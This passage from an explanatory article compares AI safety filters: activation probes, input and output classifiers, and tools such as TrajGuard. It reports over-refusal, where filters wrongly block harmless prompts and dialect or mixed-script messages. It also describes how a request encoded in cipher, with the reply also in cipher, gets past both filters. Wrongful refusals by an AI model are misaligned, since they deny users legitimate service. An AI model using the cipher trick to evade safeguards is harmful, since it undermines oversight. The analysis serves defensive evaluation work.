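The paper's probe has about 262,000 parameters, whereas the classifier that the researchers fine-tuned for comparison adds about 90 million. On biological material, the two performed about equally well at low false-alarm rates. But the fine-tuned classifier and every probe did worse on 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typing error, that contained the names of dangerous agents. Probes sometimes flagged a player's questions about a video game in which the aim is to spread a disease.

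### Checking the answer as well as the question

An output filter can catch an encoded request that the input filter missed. If a customer orders "cvarnccyr" and the chatbot replies "One pineapple pizza, coming up", the filter's word list matches the reply. The output filter will miss the reply if the customer also persuades the chatbot to answer in cipher. The customer is then likely to get worse answers, since Claude Opus 4 became much less accurate when Cunningham and colleagues disguised both its questions and its replies.

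Anthropic has moved towards judging inputs and outputs together. Its earlier system used a separate classifier for each, and testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat it, according to *Segment-Level Coherence*. That paper, written partly by Anthropic researchers, describes probes that score the whole exchange as the answer appears. The new probe flags an exchange only if several passages support the verdict, so one alarming word is not enough. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, it caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

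*TrajGuard* (2026) also monitors a model's activations while the model generates text. It stopped 95% of attacks on average across four protected models, whereas Llama Guard 3 performed badly on ciphers. On harmless requests, separate text filters caused longer delays and more wrongful refusals than TrajGuard, especially when a question only sounded dangerous.

TrajGuard typically intervened after 18 to 33 tokens but took about 86 for one kind of attack, so a service that displays text immediately could show the user a sentence or more before the answer is stopped. The protected model also has to start answering before the filter can act, so checking the output saves less computing time than blocking the request at the start.

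### The cost of blocking unusual writing

A repair can reduce misses simply by making the filter more likely to flag unusual writing. Wang and colleagues warn against this in the ethics section of *SinoGlyphBench*, noting that mixed scripts, dialect, creative typography and noisy text are not harmful in themselves.

Differences in false-alarm rates add up for people who write this way every day. Suppose a customer sends ten harmless messages and the filter's errors are independent. At X-Guard's false-alarm rate of about 1% in English, the customer has a 10% chance of having at least one message blocked. At its rate of 23% in other languages, the chance is 93%. Real customers would probably have fewer messages blocked, because the harmless texts in that test were answers to harmful prompts and may have been harder to judge than everyday messages.

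Rewording may not help either, because someone whose dialect triggers the filter has to write in the standard language or stop using the service, whereas someone whose joke resembles a threat can make the joke clearer. BanglaVeilGuard's rate of wrongful refusals was higher in dialect than in standard Bangla, which suggests that the burden can be uneven even within one language, although the comparison is based on very few prompts.

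An overall false-alarm rate can hide a large increase for a small group. If 5% of a pizzeria's customers write Bangla in Latin letters, a repair that raises their false-alarm rate from 5% to 25% raises the overall rate by only one percentage point. Before installing the repair, the owner would need to set a false-alarm limit for each language, dialect and script, and test harmless messages from each group.
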